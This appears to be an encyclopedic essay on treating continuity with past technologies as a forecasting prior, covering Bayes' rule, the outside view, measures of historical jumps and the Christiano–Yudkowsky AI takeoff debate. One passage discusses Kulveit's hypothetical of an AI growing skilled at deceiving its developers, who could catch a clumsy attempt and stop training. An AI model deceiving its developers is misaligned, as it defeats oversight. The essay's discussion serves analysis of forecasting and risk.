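# Continuity with Earlier Technologies as a Default Prior, and When Detail Should Overturn It

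## Priors, reference classes and the question at issue

A default prior of continuity is the presumption that a new technology will change the world about as gradually as most earlier technologies did, unless something known about it gives reason to expect otherwise. Forecasters who hold this prior start from the record of ships, aircraft, computers and other inventions, and depart from it only as far as facts about the new technology justify. Their critics reply that steam engines and telescopes are almost no guide to an unrelated machine, and that a forecast should rest on how the machine itself works. This epistemological disagreement could arise over any invention, but most of the explicit debate concerns artificial intelligence (AI), especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks.

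Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over AI's future are largely philosophical disagreements about how technology changes over history, though they can look like technical disputes among engineers. One of their examples shows that an appeal to history can produce a radical forecast. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams based a general "Law of Acceleration" on the rate at which coal extraction had been doubling. He later predicted that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. Adams relied on the past just as much as someone who expects AI to develop the way ships did, but he extrapolated from a different part of it.

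### Prior, evidence and posterior

A prior is the probability that someone gives to a hypothesis before taking a piece of evidence into account. The posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

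posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, writing P(E | H) for the probability of E given H, the rule becomes:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

Suppose a commuter's train runs late on one day in ten. Before she leaves home, her odds on a late train are 1 to 9. At the station she finds the platform unusually crowded, which happens on 60% of the days when the train is late and on 15% of the days when it is on time. The likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4, and her posterior odds are 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. The crowd has roughly tripled her estimate, but the train is still more likely to be on time. Then the departure board shows a delay. If the board does this on 90% of late days and 1% of on-time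 days, however crowded the platform is, the new likelihood ratio is 90. Her odds rise to 40 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

On a line where trains run late only one day in a hundred, the same crowd would leave the probability at about 4%, but the crowd and the board together would still raise it to about 78%. When the evidence is weak, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. Strong evidence can outweigh the prior, though the prior still has some influence.

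The commuter's figure of one day in ten is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in a set of earlier cases. That set, here the past runs of her train, is the reference class. She could instead have used every train on the line, or only the trains on wet Mondays, and each class would have produced a different base rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

A base rate often supplies the prior, but the two are different. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977) define base-rate data by its content, the distribution of outcomes in similar cases, and a prior by its place in the order in which a person learns things. A person can hold a prior without having counted any cases, and can learn a base rate late. In the debate over new technologies, the default prior is the probability one starts from before using any fact specific to the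 new system. The claim that the historical frequency of sudden advances should set this probability needs a separate argument.

### The outside view and the inside view

Kahneman and Tversky wanted to improve expert forecasts. They distinguished information about the particular case from base-rate data, which describe how similar cases turned out. A publisher predicting the sales of a new novel has information about its author, style and plot, and can use the sales figures of other novels as base-rate data. The research they reviewed suggested that people rely mainly on the particulars, even when these are scanty and unreliable.

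Planning was their main example. Someone who plans a building thinks through its components and sees that a strike, a late delivery and unusually bad weather are each unlikely. The probability of at least one such problem may still be substantial. For example, with ten independent hazards of 5% each, it is about 40%. Someone taking an "external" approach instead looks up how long such projects usually take.

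Kahneman had experienced the difference himself. He and Dan Lovallo told the story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), and the web post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints the passage. In 1976 he was on a team writing a curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how many more months the team would need to finish a draft for the Ministry of Education. The answers, including his own, ranged from 18 to 30 months.

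He then asked a team member who was an expert in curriculum development to recall other teams that had built a curriculum where none existed, and how long they had needed to finish from a comparable stage. The expert answered that about 40% of them had eventually given up. Of the others, he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. Kahneman asked whether their own team was better than those. The expert said no, and rated it slightly below average in resources and potential. The members dropped the subject and carried on, and they finished about eight years later.

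The expert already knew the other teams' record when he took part in the first round of estimates, but he did not apply it until someone asked. *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, by Kahneman, describes the original estimates as closer to a best-case scenario than to a realistic assessment. A single project proves little about forecasting in general, but it shows how much the two methods' estimates can differ when the same people apply them to the same project on the same day.

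Considering similar cases later became known as the outside view, and working from the details as the inside view. Kahneman's book credits the names to him and Tversky, but in McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*, Lovallo recalls that he and Kahneman came up with them around 1993.

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a correction that combines what a forecaster knows about the case at hand with the average for similar cases. Suppose an editor's impression of a manuscript suggests sales of 12,000 copies, while books of that type sell 4,000 on average. The editor believes he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so they rescale his accuracy to run from zero (chance) to one (perfect), which gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast moves 0.6 of the way from the average to his impression, which is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000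 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. An editor who could do no better than chance should predict 4,000 for every book of that type.

They foresaw the complaint that such a forecaster will hardly ever predict an exceptional outcome. They answered that a fallible predictor can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many others as exceptional. They suggested the procedure as a way to improve practice, but nobody had yet evaluated it systematically.

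They also wrote that some problems are essentially unique, such as predicting the date of an effective cure for leukemia, and that the expert then has only the particulars to go on. Changing the unit sometimes makes different cases comparable. The costs of developing two very different products are hard to compare, but their percentage cost overruns are easy to compare, because overruns depend on how realistically people plan.

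Both terms have since acquired looser meanings. Daniel Kokotajlo, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), lists what he had heard people call the outside view: extrapolating a trend, deferring to expert surveys or markets, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. His list for the inside view includes having any model at all and deferring to a few trusted people. One well-known model of AI timelines appears on both lists. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses of "outside view" involved a reference class, and he objected that people were giving other methods undeserved credibility because reference-class forecasting was well regarded. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* adds that the terms are also used to distinguish a person's own impression from the view they reach after considering what others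 think.

Reference-class reasoning means predicting how a case will turn out from what happened in similar cases, while mechanistic reasoning means predicting it from a model of how the thing works.

### From curricula to technologies

The economist Robin Hanson (2005) applied the distinction to invention in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a message to an email list. He asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process that will produce an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations took. Hanson asked about duration, but much of the later debate has been about the shape of progress, especially whether a new technology will bring a jump, an advance well beyond the earlier trend in some metric.

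*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), by the research group AI Impacts, sets out the argument in two steps. It measures a jump by the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. In 2007, for instance, computer chess jumped by a little over five years of progress at the previous rate. Like the percentage overrun, this unit allows comparisons between things as different as chess programs and ships.

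AI Impacts first asks how likely a jump is "with no particular knowledge of AGI as a technology", and then whether AGI differs from other technologies in a way that makes a jump more likely. Kahneman likewise asked the curriculum expert how the other teams had fared and whether there was anything special about their own.

The group's answer to the opening question was that the chance is quite low. Jumps of more than about ten years seemed rare on measures people naturally care about. The group had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases, though its search was not yet complete. It excluded trivial cases where a count goes from zero to one, such as the number of scooters of a given brand on the first day of production.

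It then considered the proposed reasons for treating AGI as an exception. One is that copying software costs little, so a single working AGI could soon become a great many. AI Impacts replied that nearly every product is expensive to develop and cheaper to reproduce, and that if this caused jumps, jumps would be very common. Under Bayes' rule, a feature that the new system shares with almost all earlier ones has a likelihood ratio close to one, and the base rate already includes any effect it has.

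An argument for an exception therefore has to show both that the new system has some unusual feature and that this feature tends to produce jumps. For example, one suggestion is that intelligence may rest on a single simple algorithm, so that whoever finds it advances a long way at once. AI Impacts said it would find this compelling if there were strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple among innovations, and evidence that very simple innovations tend to cause jumps. The group found the arguments for an exception uncompelling, though not decisively so, and considered the question open.

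### The question in three parts

Someone can accept the arithmetic of Bayes' rule and still reject this way of applying it. The dispute comes down to three questions:

1. Is smooth change the right starting point for someone who knows nothing specific about the new system? This concerns the prior odds, and whether a count of past jumps, or ignorance alone, can justify them.
2. How far may specific knowledge move the estimate? This concerns the likelihood ratio. If the prior probability of a jump is one in ten, a fact must be nine times as probable with a jump as without one to make the jump an even bet. The commuter could count crowded platforms, but nobody has such counts for most facts about a new technology, and the participants argue from imagined cases instead, such as what a person in 1800 should have expected of a bomb based on unknown physics.
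3. When should earlier cases outweigh a model of the new system? The likelihood ratio usually comes from such a model, and the model may be wrong.

Defenders of continuity as the starting point include the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, and Katja Grace, who reported on AI Impacts' search for historical jumps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares argue that the workings of the system itself should decide the matter. The fullest statement of both positions is a series of written exchanges from 2021, in which all of them except Grace took part. Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated similar questions in 2008.

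The positions are closer than their labels make them sound. Bensinger proposed as common ground that human history has mostly been gradual, without a succession of inventions that made their first owners invincible. Shah described continuity as an initial prior that the details of a technology could change radically, and said he had not yet seen such a detail for AI. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, a sudden passage from ordinary AI to AI that transforms the world, at about one in three, according to Scott Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

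## What counts as continuous change

Anyone who presumes that a new technology will change the world continuously has to say what would count as a break. "Continuous" may mean that a curve has no gaps, that it never climbs faster than some limit, that it stays near the earlier trend, that observers can see the change coming, or that society feels the effects gradually. A technology can be continuous in some of these senses but not others.

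### Steps and steep slopes

Mathematical continuity is a weak condition. A quantity changes continuously at a moment if, for every tolerance, however small, it stays within that tolerance of its value then throughout some period around that moment. The Heaviside step function, which is 0 before a certain time and 1 from then on, fails this condition at the step because it moves by a whole unit however short the period. In *Continuity Assumptions*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2022) compared it with a curve that climbs from 0 to 1 very steeply but without a gap, and that looks the same from far enough away.

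The steep curve passes through every value in between, which Kulveit considers the important difference. If an AI's skill at deception follows such a curve, at some point an AI will try to deceive people and do it badly. Its developers can catch it, learn from it and stop the training. If the skill follows the step function, the first deceptive AI they meet is already good at deception.

A commenter asked Kulveit whether the distinction between continuous and discontinuous change would matter if an AI went from a preschooler's intelligence to far beyond human intelligence in 24 hours. He replied that it would, because a system able to learn so quickly would probably have shown unusual abilities beforehand, and developers with fast enough monitoring could halt it partway. Another commenter thought the distinction disappears once change happens faster than people can observe, decide and act.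 The two answers are compatible, but Kulveit's assumes a lot about developers. An intermediate stage that lasts an hour is useful only to developers who check more than once an hour and are willing to stop.

This suggests a stronger condition, a limit on steepness. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of the post proposed Lipschitz continuity, which requires some number L such that, for all times s and t,

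|f(t) − f(s)| ≤ L × |t − s|

The quantity f can then never change by more than L per unit of time. The step function fails this condition for every value of L, but the 24-hour climb passes if L is large enough, so the condition is useful only when L is specified. A sensible value depends on who has to respond. For a regulator who needs two years to write a rule, a two-month climb is effectively a step.

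The steepness also depends on the horizontal axis. Kulveit noted that the progress of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's programs for the board game Go, looks much less like a jump when plotted against the effort spent on learning instead of the calendar date.

People also disagree about whether the curve describes one system or a series of them. In a conversation quoted in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Nate Soares said his main claim was that new systems would start on much steeper curves than old ones, not that a single AI would leap forward during its training. He compared this to Google's search engine, which improved very fast between not working and working a little. Katja Grace replied that she, too, usually meant one system doing much better than the previous one.

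### Distance from the trend

Historical records consist of separate dated observations, and a continuous line can always connect them. No such record can therefore distinguish a step from a steep slope. Measuring jumps in years of past progress avoids the problem. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the exact calculation:

(new value − last value) / (earlier progress per year) − (years since the last value)

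Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention has since raised it to 800. At the earlier rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the measure jumped 95 years ahead of its trend. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values.

The group calls jumps of more than ten years moderate and jumps of more than a hundred years large. It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judges it a clear departure from an established trend, since a point far from a noisy trend is not very surprising. The formula subtracts the years that have passed, so a sudden return to the old trend after a century of stagnation does not count as a jump, though people who lived through it might well call it one.

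The result depends heavily on the curve the researcher fits to past data. AI Impacts assumes a linear or exponential trend unless the data very clearly follow something else. The steamship Great Eastern, which first sailed in the late 1850s, shows how much this matters. It measured 22,990 tons by the "builder's old measurement", a formula for cargo capacity, while the Duke of Wellington, a record-size warship of 1852, measured 3,759.

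AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* had no long record for ships in general, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships instead. The Great Eastern was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend for those warships in tonnage and 407 years ahead in displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside. These figures imply that warships had been growing by a little over 0.4% a year, a rate at which a sixfold increase takes more than four centuries.

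However, the warships' growth had been accelerating, and a hyperbola fits their tonnage well:

tonnage = [1 / (c × year + d)]^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants, and c is negative. The denominator shrinks steadily and reaches zero in about 1869, when the formula gives an infinite size. Before then, tonnage doubles each time the number of years left until that date falls to an eighth of its earlier value. The curve reaches every ship size by 1869, so a ship launched in 1858, as the Great Eastern was, can be at most 11 years ahead of it. The Great Eastern was 11 years ahead. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives a range of 11 to 13 years for the two measures of size.

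Neither curve is clearly right. The navy's tonnage record contains eleven jumps of more than ten years when measured against the exponential trend, and none when measured against the hyperbola. But the hyperbola's close fit to the past didn't make it useful for predicting the next decade. It predicted ships of unlimited size within a few years, and it actually took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the Great Eastern.

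The choice of measure also matters. The Great Eastern stood out much less by length. Nuño Sempere, in a separate investigation that AI Impacts cites, found that other ships took 41 years to surpass it in length. His figure also measures the jump differently, by how long other ships took to catch up rather than how long the old trend would have taken.

Technologies can also change pace without a jump, so looking only for jumps can miss most of what happened. According to Grace, the rate of growth in the land speed record changed greatly and suddenly, but new records followed one another so closely that none was far ahead of the long-run average. The greatest intensity of light that people could produce rose by about half a percent a year until around 1943, and then by an average of 90% a year for 65 years. Its doubling time fell from about 140 years to about 13 months. Grace found a large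 jump at the turning point but did not consider it robust.

### Jumps that people can see coming

A jump is not necessarily a surprise. The intercontinental ballistic missile, first tested successfully in 1957, cut the time needed to send a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes, by Grace's rough estimate. Until then, the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic had been by ship and, later, by plane.

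A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on the speed it reaches at the start. To cross the Atlantic at its narrowest, it needs to reach about 7,000 knots, far faster than any plane of the time. Rockets had been improving faster than planes, but until they reached that speed they could not make the crossing, so they did not affect the record. Grace concludes that an observer who followed both trends could have predicted the jump.

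Passenger flight followed a similar pattern. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. With enough range, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships. But crossing the Atlantic non-stop required a range of some 1,600 miles, and planes kept getting faster for years before they could fly that far. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop crossing in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Range and speed had both improved gradually, but the Atlantic speed record jumped because planes couldn't set it until they had enough range to cross.

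Smooth change can be unpredictable. An exchange rate usually moves very little from one minute to the next, but nobody can reliably predict where it will be in a year.

### Effects on the economy

Christiano proposed a test for the social sense of continuity. He predicted in 2018 that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, and over eight years before it first doubled within two. He calls this a slow takeoff, but doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. World output has been growing by 3% to 4% a year, which doubles it in about twenty years. The test therefore requires an intermediate stage in which the economy grows several times faster than today but has not yet reached 100% a year.

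AI Impacts applied the general form of the test to estimates of past world output, asking whether output had ever doubled in n years without an earlier doubling in 4n years or less. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having doubled in any earlier period of 4,000 years. Output also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, probably without having doubled in any earlier period of 24,000 years, though the records are sparse. On these figures, a failure of Christiano's test would be very unusual but would have a precedent.

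AI could also improve gradually and still fail the world output test. The LessWrong post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that if AI starts as a tiny part of the economy and grows much faster than the rest, it hardly affects total output until shortly before it dominates.

A commenter on the post replied that this depends on how fast AI's output grows. Suppose human output is 1 and AI can fully replace human work, so that the two outputs add up. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from 1/81 to 1, and the total from about 1.01 to 2. With some ordinary growth in human output, the total would have more than doubled in those four years, so the prediction holds.

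The criterion fails if AI output grows tenfold a year. The total first doubles within one year when AI output rises from 0.125 to 1.25, taking the total from 1.125 to 2.25. Over the previous four years, the total had grown by only about 12.5%, plus ordinary growth. AI output followed a smooth exponential curve in both cases.

Yudkowsky objected to the measure for another reason. In his 2021 debate with Christiano, he said he expected economic output to stay on trend until an AI ended the world, because regulation would keep most useful inventions off the market. He argued that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval takes years. He was willing to argue that no four-year doubling of output would come first. The test therefore separates the two men's predictions, but it partly measures how quickly institutions let people use a new technology.

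### A smooth cause with a sharp effect

The nuclear chain reaction is a hard case for anyone who infers gradual effects from gradual causes. A neutron that splits an atomic nucleus releases further neutrons, which may split more nuclei. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the present one. One starting neutron is followed on average by k neutrons, then k², then k³, and the total over all generations is

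S = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If k is below 1, the terms shrink and the sum, S, is finite. Multiplying S by k gives the same series without its first term, which is 1, so S − kS = 1 and S = 1/(1 − k). If k is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit.

| Multiplication factor k | Total neutrons per starting neutron | Neutrons in the 10,000th generation per starting neutron |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | practically none |
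| 0.99 | 100 | practically none |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.000045 |
| 1 | no limit | 1 |
| 1.001 | no limit | about 22,000 |

When a chain reaction's multiplication factor, k, goes from 0.999 to 1.001, it rises by about 0.2%. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k is above 1, the reaction grows until something else stops it, such as a lack of fuel.

Whether this is a step or a steep slope depends on how long the reaction runs. After 10,000 generations, the total per starting neutron is about 1,000 at k = 0.999, 10,000 at k = 1 and 22 million at k = 1.001, and intermediate values of k give every total in between. This is one of Kulveit's steep curves, and it gets steeper with each generation, but only an endless reaction has a true break at k = 1. However, 10,000 generations of a chain reaction pass very quickly.

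Yudkowsky used the example against Christiano's argument that an AI mediocre at improving itself will come before an AI that is great at it. He did not deny that such precursors would exist, but argued that a precursor with nearly the same design can have a tiny fraction of the effect. One hour before the first reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction, he said, there was a reactor that almost did.

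Logically, a smooth change in a design does not guarantee a smooth change in what the design does. But we cannot determine from the arithmetic whether self-improving AI has anything like a multiplication factor, or how quickly that factor would pass 1. Christiano rejected such models of AI outright.

If k in this example rises by 0.001 a year from 0.990, the total per starting neutron goes from 100 to 111, 125 and 143, reaching 500 in the eighth year and 1,000 in the ninth. In the tenth year, when k reaches 1, the total has no limit. This is a hyperbola, like the one that fits the warships. An observer who fitted an exponential trend to the early totals would greatly underestimate the later ones. One who plotted k would see a straight line and could read off the date when it reaches 1, but would need to know that k is the quantity to plot and that the total becomes unlimited at 1.

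### Whether the claim can fail

In hindsight, someone can nearly always find a quantity that rose smoothly. Yudkowsky complained that some step in a process is always continuous on some level, and that the real world can "do discontinuous things to you anyways". AI progress could be called continuous if AI improved gradually over thirty years, or if an AI rewrote itself in an afternoon through thousands of versions, each slightly better than the last. Predicting only that progress will be continuous therefore doesn't rule out either outcome.

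The choice of starting point leaves just as much room for judgment. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) reports that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value. Checking this for the steam engine requires deciding which machine came first. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines, while the steam-driven devices of antiquity, more than 1,500 years earlier, did almost nothing useful. The steam engine therefore fits the pattern only if the ancient devices count as its first version.

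This objection defeats the claim that every technology improves smoothly on some measure. We would find such a measure whether or not progress was gradual in any important respect, so finding one is little evidence that it was (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). The claim that progress on a particular measure, named today, will stay within ten years of its trend is different because it can turn out false.

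People looking for jumps can also choose a measure that suits them. AI Impacts gives the example of one grocery store's weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street, which soared when her household found that the store had the cheapest seltzer. The group excludes measures that someone has constructed to contain a jump and measures nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. Kulveit answered the objection similarly. He expected some curves to jump and others to stay smooth whatever happened, and said the dispute was about the dimensions that matter.

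Christiano insisted that the measure be chosen before the outcome is known. Yudkowsky had said that recent advances in AI caught people with Christiano's views off guard. Christiano answered that anyone claiming this has to "say something in advance" about what they expect to happen. He favoured money as the measure because he knew no other general way to tell whether an advance was a big deal to people.

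Christiano also gave the example of Codex, OpenAI's programming model, which was then new. He predicted that its value would quickly reach some starting level below $10 million a year and then roughly double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to feel very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two.

A forecast as broad as Yudkowsky's is hard to refute, but it gets less credit when the narrower one comes true. Suppose Christiano gave steady doubling a probability of 60%, and someone who thought almost anything possible gave it 20%. If steady doubling then occurred, it would favour Christiano's view by three to one.

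Income is also a flawed measure. Yudkowsky pointed out that competition can keep a company's earnings far below the value its product creates, so income might stay flat while usefulness jumps. He and Christiano discussed betting on whether Codex's income would follow a smooth exponential or something jumpier, but they ended the conversation without agreeing on terms. They would also have had to fix the curve and the permitted deviation in advance, or the result could have been as open to argument as the size of the Great Eastern's jump. Christiano's test of world output specifies all of this, but on Yudkowsky's view nobody would be left to settle the bet.

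## Whether ignorance alone favours smooth change

Forecasters who agree on a measure, and on how large a departure from its trend counts as a jump, still need a starting probability that a jump will occur. Most defenders of continuity take theirs from the record of past inventions. A more ambitious defence would show that even someone who knew nothing about the new system, or about any earlier one, should lean towards smooth change.

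### Dividing up the possibilities

The best-known rule for assigning probabilities without evidence is the principle of indifference, which John Maynard Keynes named in 1921. Under this rule, someone who knows of no reason to favour any of several alternatives should give them all the same probability. If a prize is behind one of three doors, each door gets a probability of one third. The rule can give conflicting probabilities when there is more than one way to list the alternatives.

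Keynes imagined a book whose cover we have not seen. The cover may be red or not red, and we have no reason to favour either, so the probability of red is 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 for black and 1/2 for blue. The philosopher of science John Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that these three probabilities add up to 3/2, but the probabilities of outcomes that exclude one another cannot add up to more than 1.

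"Jump or no jump" works like "red or not red". Treating the two as equally likely gives a jump a probability of 1/2. Listing no jump, a moderate jump and a large jump raises it to 2/3, and listing no jump alongside jumps of 1 unit, 2 units and so on up to 99 raises it to 99%. Someone who favours continuity can lower the probability by listing progress that ends up less than one year ahead of the trend, one to two years ahead, and so on up to ten, with everything larger as an eleventh alternative. A jump of more than ten years then has a probability of 1/11, or about 9%. If the list of sizes never ends, the probabilities can't all be equal, because an endless sum of equal positive numbers exceeds 1 and an endless sum of zeros is 0. The sizes therefore need unequal weights, and the principle doesn't determine how quickly the weights should shrink.

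We need evidence to know when the obvious remedy, using the most detailed list of cases, gives the right chances. Two tossed coins can land in four ways, so the chance of one head and one tail is 1/2, although a list of "no heads, one head, two heads" would suggest 1/3. Norton argues that we use the four-way list because we know how coin tosses work. Two rare coins in a collector's display case, by contrast, probably show one side each, since the collector wants visitors to see both. For two photons that can each be in one of two states, physicists count three equally likely arrangements instead of the four on the detailed list. They count differently for electrons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) notes that nobody could have worked this out without evidence.

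For a continuous quantity there is no most detailed list. The encyclopedia illustrates this with an example adapted from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If all lengths are equally likely, the probability that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less is 1/2. But a cube with a half-foot side has faces of 1/4 square foot and a volume of 1/8 cubic foot, so the same event has probability 1/4 if all face areas up to one square foot are equally likely, and 1/8 if all volumes up to one cubic foot are equally likely.

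The speed of progress raises the same problem. Suppose a forecaster knows only that a new technology's performance takes between one and ten years to double. If she treats all doubling times in that range as equally likely, the chance that it doubles in less than two years is 1/9, or 11%. The same range can be expressed as 0.1 to 1 doublings per year. If she treats all of those rates as equally likely, the chance becomes 5/9, or 56%.

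The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to rescue the principle by requiring the same probabilities for every equivalent wording of a problem. In this example, the forecaster can meet his condition by spreading her probability evenly over the logarithm of the doubling time, and both wordings then give 30%. But the answer still depends on the limits she began with. If the slowest possible doubling time is a hundred years instead of ten, the 30% falls to 15%, and without limits no such distribution exists.

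Norton thinks the principle starts from a truism, that someone with no reason to prefer one possibility should not prefer it, and then wrongly assumes that probabilities can always express this lack of preference. He argues that a person in complete ignorance should give the same degree of support to every outcome that logic leaves open. "A jump" then gets the same support as "a jump of exactly three units", but probabilities can't be assigned this way if jumps of other sizes are also possible. Other critics would represent ignorance with the whole range of probabilities from 0 to 1. On either view, ignorance favours neither continuity nor jumps.

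A prior that looks neutral can also involve strong assumptions. The statistician Andrew Gelman discusses a trial in Jamaica in which a programme for small children seemed to raise their later earnings by 42%. For simplicity, he supposes a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 82%. An analyst who starts with a flat prior, treating all effects as equally likely, must then consider an effect of 82% as plausible as one of 2%, which Gelman calls ridiculous. He suggests a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which brings the estimate down to about 8%. That prior is a strong presumption that new things make little difference, and Gelman says the analyst would have to justify it from earlier research.

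### Learning from a run of cases

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession seems to get a prediction out of very little. If something has happened s times in n trials, the probability that it happens in the next one is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace applied his rule of succession to the sunrise. Taking recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds on the sun rising tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1. He added that the odds are far higher for someone who understands what regulates the days. Applied to a hundred technologies that all developed smoothly, the rule gives a 1/102 chance, or about 1%, that the next one will jump.

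*The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) shows that this result requires two assumptions. The cases must be exchangeable, meaning that the probability of any sequence of outcomes depends only on how many of each kind it contains, not on their order. Every possible total must also be equally likely. With three technologies, for example, zero, one, two and three jumps must each have a probability of one in four.

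| Jumps among three technologies | Possible orders | Probability of each order if all totals are equally likely | Probability of each order if all orders are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

Suppose the first two of three technologies developed smoothly. If every possible number of smooth technologies, from zero to three, is equally likely, then three smooth technologies have a probability of 1/4, and two smooth ones followed by a jump have a probability of 1/12. The odds are therefore three to one that the third is smooth, as in Laplace's rule of succession. If all eight sequences of smooth developments and jumps are equally likely instead, each has a probability of 1/8. The third technology is then as likely to jump as not, and the same would be true of the next technology after a thousand smooth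 ones. Both assignments apply the principle of indifference, but the second makes it impossible to learn from experience.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to make induction a branch of logic, at first preferred to treat every possible total number of jumps as equally likely. He later accepted a whole range of rules. If a jump and smooth change start out equally likely, and s of the first n technologies jumped, these rules give the next one a (s + λ/2) / (n + λ) chance of a jump. A larger λ means slower learning. Laplace's rule has λ = 2. With λ = 200, the chance of a jump is still 33% after a hundred smooth technologies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the standard objection that any particular choice of λ is arbitrary.

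Exchangeability is the more important assumption. It implies that a forecaster could swap the steam engine and the new system in her list without changing any probability. Someone who thinks inventions have become more abrupt over the centuries, or that the new system has little in common with the others, will not accept this. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about this, so the rule cannot settle their dispute.

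The forecaster must also decide what counts as a trial. Laplace's rule gives any event that has never happened a 50% chance on the first trial. The chance that it happens in the first year is therefore 50% if a trial is a year, but 365/366, or 99.7%, if a trial is a day. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* points out that this problem is worst when there has been little time to observe, as is usual with a new technology.

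One proposed fix, in *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, changes the chance of an event in the next year, after N years without one, from 1/(N + 2) to 1/(N + M + 2). The forecaster picks M so that the first year's chance is reasonable. For nuclear war after 1949, M = 50 makes the first year's chance about 2%. That figure is sensible, but it comes from what people know about wars and governments.

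Even if we accept the rule, it supports only a modest kind of continuity. After n smooth cases, the probability that all N cases will be smooth is (n + 1)/(N + 1). After a hundred smooth technologies, the chance that the first thousand will all be smooth is only about 10%, and it approaches zero as N grows. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2024) calls this consequence apparently counterintuitive. It seems about right for technologies, since a person can expect the next invention to develop smoothly and still expect a jump eventually.

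### Continuing in which respect

A forecaster who drops the formulas and says only that things will probably go on as before has predicted very little, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s. He called an object "grue" if it is green and examined before some future time T, or blue and not examined before T. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If emeralds go on being green, an emerald first examined after T will be green, but if they go on being grue, it will be blue.

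The date in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to reject it, because which definitions mention a date depends on which words we start with. Goodman also defined "bleen", with the two colours swapped. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if examined before T and bleen otherwise, so their definition of "green" would mention a date. W. V. Quine answered that green is a natural kind and grue is not. He may well be right, but scientists find out which kinds are natural by investigating the world.

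Technology offers more realistic examples than blue emeralds. By 2000, solar power had been getting cheaper for decades but still cost more than coal power. If coal's price stayed the same, solar could not keep falling in price at the same rate and also remain more expensive forever. The growth of the Royal Navy's warships had been accelerating by the 1850s, so a forecaster could project the current growth rate or the acceleration, but not both. Henry Adams, too, expected the doubling he saw to continue. The future must resemble the past in some respects but cannot in all, so a default prior of continuity has no content until the forecaster specifies what will continue.

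### Facts behind an induction

In *A Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2003) concludes from such cases that no general rule of induction exists. His main example compares two inferences of the same form: some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all do, and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do. The first is so safe that chemistry books rely on measurements of a few samples, but the second is weak because "wax" names many different mixtures of hydrocarbons.

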